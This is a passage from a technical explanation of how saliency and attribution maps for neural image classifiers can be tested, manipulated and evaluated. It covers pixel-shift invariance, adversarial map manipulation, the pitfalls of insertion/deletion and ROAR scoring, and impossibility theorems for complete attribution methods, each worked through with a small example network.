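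The distance also depends on how the hidden units are numbered. If we swap channels A and B in the running example, along with their output weights, the network's function and every map stay the same. But no path has nonzero probability under both numberings, so H is 1. Two networks trained separately to do the same job would probably be far apart for this reason alone. The distance is also insensitive to scale, since it is 0 between a network and a copy with both output weights doubled.

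A user who sees only an unchanged map can't tell that the weights were scrambled, even if the distance is large. The paper does not claim that a large distance makes such a map acceptable.

### Adding a constant to every pixel

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test that adds a constant to every pixel and adjusts the first layer's biases so that all later values stay the same. They argue that the map should stay the same too.

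In the running example, adding 1 turns the image into (2, 4, 3, 1). Filter A adds two pixels, so its values rise by 2, and changing its shift from −2 to −4 cancels the rise. Filter B subtracts one pixel from the other and needs no correction. The gates, the path weights and the output stay the same, but the contributions change:

| | Original coding | Shifted coding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 2, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0, 2) |
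| Gradient times input | (0, 6, 0, 0) | (0, 8, 0, 2) |
| Total of the pixel paths | 6 | 10 |
| Total of the bias paths | −5 | −9 |
| Integrated Gradients from an all-zero image | (0, 3.6, −1.6, 0) | (0, 3.43, −3.43, 2) |
| z⁺ rule | (0, 0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0, 0.57, 0.43, 0) |

The pixel paths gain 4 and the bias paths lose 4. Sharing Ratio Decomposition also changes, because it divides the bias according to the size of the inputs. At the second position, its ratios go from 1.4 and −0.4 to 1.71 and −0.71.

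Integrated Gradients passes if the baseline moves with the pixels. Starting from (1, 1, 1, 1), which now represents black, it gives (0, 3.6, −1.6, 0) again. Gradient times input in effect uses a fixed baseline of 0. Many image classifiers subtract the average colour of their training photographs before the first layer, so 0 means an average shade and a black pixel can have a large contribution.

Whether the change in the map is a fault therefore depends on whether zero means something to the user. If 0 means "no light", it makes sense to measure contributions from 0, and recoding the pixels changes the question. The division between pixels and biases is arbitrary if 0 was chosen arbitrarily in preprocessing.

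### Redrawing a map with a small change

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, showed that someone can change a photograph almost invisibly and make its map resemble a chosen target. The attack searches for a nearby image x′ that minimises

‖map of x′ − target map‖² + γ × ‖output for x′ − original output‖²,

where γ sets how strongly it protects the output. Improving x′ step by step requires the derivative of the map. In a ReLU network that derivative is zero for the plain gradient except where a gate flips, so they replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation, the softplus, during the search.

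The running example is easy to manipulate near the image (1, 3, 1.5, 0), where two B positions tie for the maximum:

| Value of pixel 3 | Output | Plain gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 1 | (0, 2, 0, 2) | (0, 6, 0, 0) |
| 1.49 | 0.96 | (0, 0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 5.96, 0) |

Changing one pixel by 0.02 moves all the credit from pixel 2 to pixel 3 and hardly changes the output. A large network has millions of gates, so an attacker can look for a combination of gate flips that produces the desired map while their effects on the output cancel.

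A smoother network is harder to attack. *Playing the Network Backward* describes a later defence by Dombrowski and colleagues that trains networks with softplus units from the start. The slope of a softplus with temperature θ changes by at most 1/(4θ) per unit change in the pre-activation. With θ = 1, moving a pre-activation from 0.01 to −0.01 changes the slope by about 0.005, while a ReLU's slope changes by 1. Max pools would also need a smooth replacement, because the flip in the running example happens in a pool.

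A map that is easy to manipulate can still be correct, since both gradients in the table are correct for their own images. The test shows that one map provides little information about nearby images. Sharing Ratio Decomposition resisted such attacks, but resistance does not prove that a map is correct, since a constant map would resist perfectly.

### What insertion and deletion scores measure

Insertion and deletion tests check a map against the network's real behaviour, but a network cannot ignore a pixel. The tester has to put some value in its place, and the result depends on that value. In the running example, replacing one pixel at a time lowers the output by these amounts:

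| Replacement | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Grey (2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Replacing a pixel with the value it already has changes nothing, so which pixel matters depends on the replacement value. Pixel 4 is already black, so when the replacement is black, pixel 3 matters and pixel 4 does not. The result reverses when the replacement is grey, because pixel 3 is already grey.

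Blank pixels also create patterns that were not in the photograph. Filter B responds to a bright pixel followed by a dark one. Blackening pixel 3 creates an artificial edge next to bright pixel 2, and the filter's response to it causes half of the fall of 4. In a real network, blank pixels can make the image very unlike the training data, and the score may drop for that reason. Blurred patches, which Binder and colleagues used, create softer edges, but the resulting images are still unusual.

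Retraining the network on the altered images, as in ROAR, gets it used to blanked pixels, but the mask itself can carry information about the class, as Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) point out in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*. If a map correctly marks a bird and the tester blanks those pixels, the new network may learn to recognise the bird-shaped hole. Its accuracy then stays high, and the correct map gets a poor score. ROAR also fails to identify methods that lose class information. According to *When Explanations Lie*, it rated Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation equally badly, below a random ranking.

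Redundant evidence is another difficulty. If a photograph contains two dogs and the map marks only one, removing the marked dog may barely lower the score. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore prefer to remove the lowest-ranked inputs first and see how many can go before the network's accuracy drops. They tested this on small datasets built from logical rules, so they could work out which inputs were necessary. Every attribution method they examined missed necessary information in some cases, and many gave positive scores to inputs that were irrelevant to the class. These datasets are far simpler than photographs, so the results show that the methods can fail but not how often they fail on images.

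### A limit on complete methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. If the set of possible networks is rich enough, no complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients, can do better than random guessing at questions such as whether brightening a pixel would raise the score.

Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 6 × ReLU(x − 0.5) be two networks that each take a single pixel x. Both give 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0, completeness requires the pixel's attribution at x = 1 to be 1 in both. But brightening the pixel from there raises f and lowers g, and a user can't tell from the attribution which network they have.

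The plain gradient is correct on this question, with 1 for f and −2 for g, but it fails on larger changes. The network h(x) = x + ReLU(2 − 4x) has the same output and slope as f at x = 1, so gradient times input is 1 for both. Setting the pixel to 0, however, lowers f to 0 and raises h to 2.

The theorem describes the worst case, and a trained network may behave more regularly than g or h. How regularly has to be measured. But the running example shows the problem without any special construction, since Integrated Gradients gives pixel 3 a negative value even though blackening that pixel lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the network on inputs that answer it. For a 224 × 224 photograph, blackening each pixel in turn would take 50,176 runs, but a user who only wants to know whether the book beside the dog mattered can start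 with a single run in which the book is blackened.
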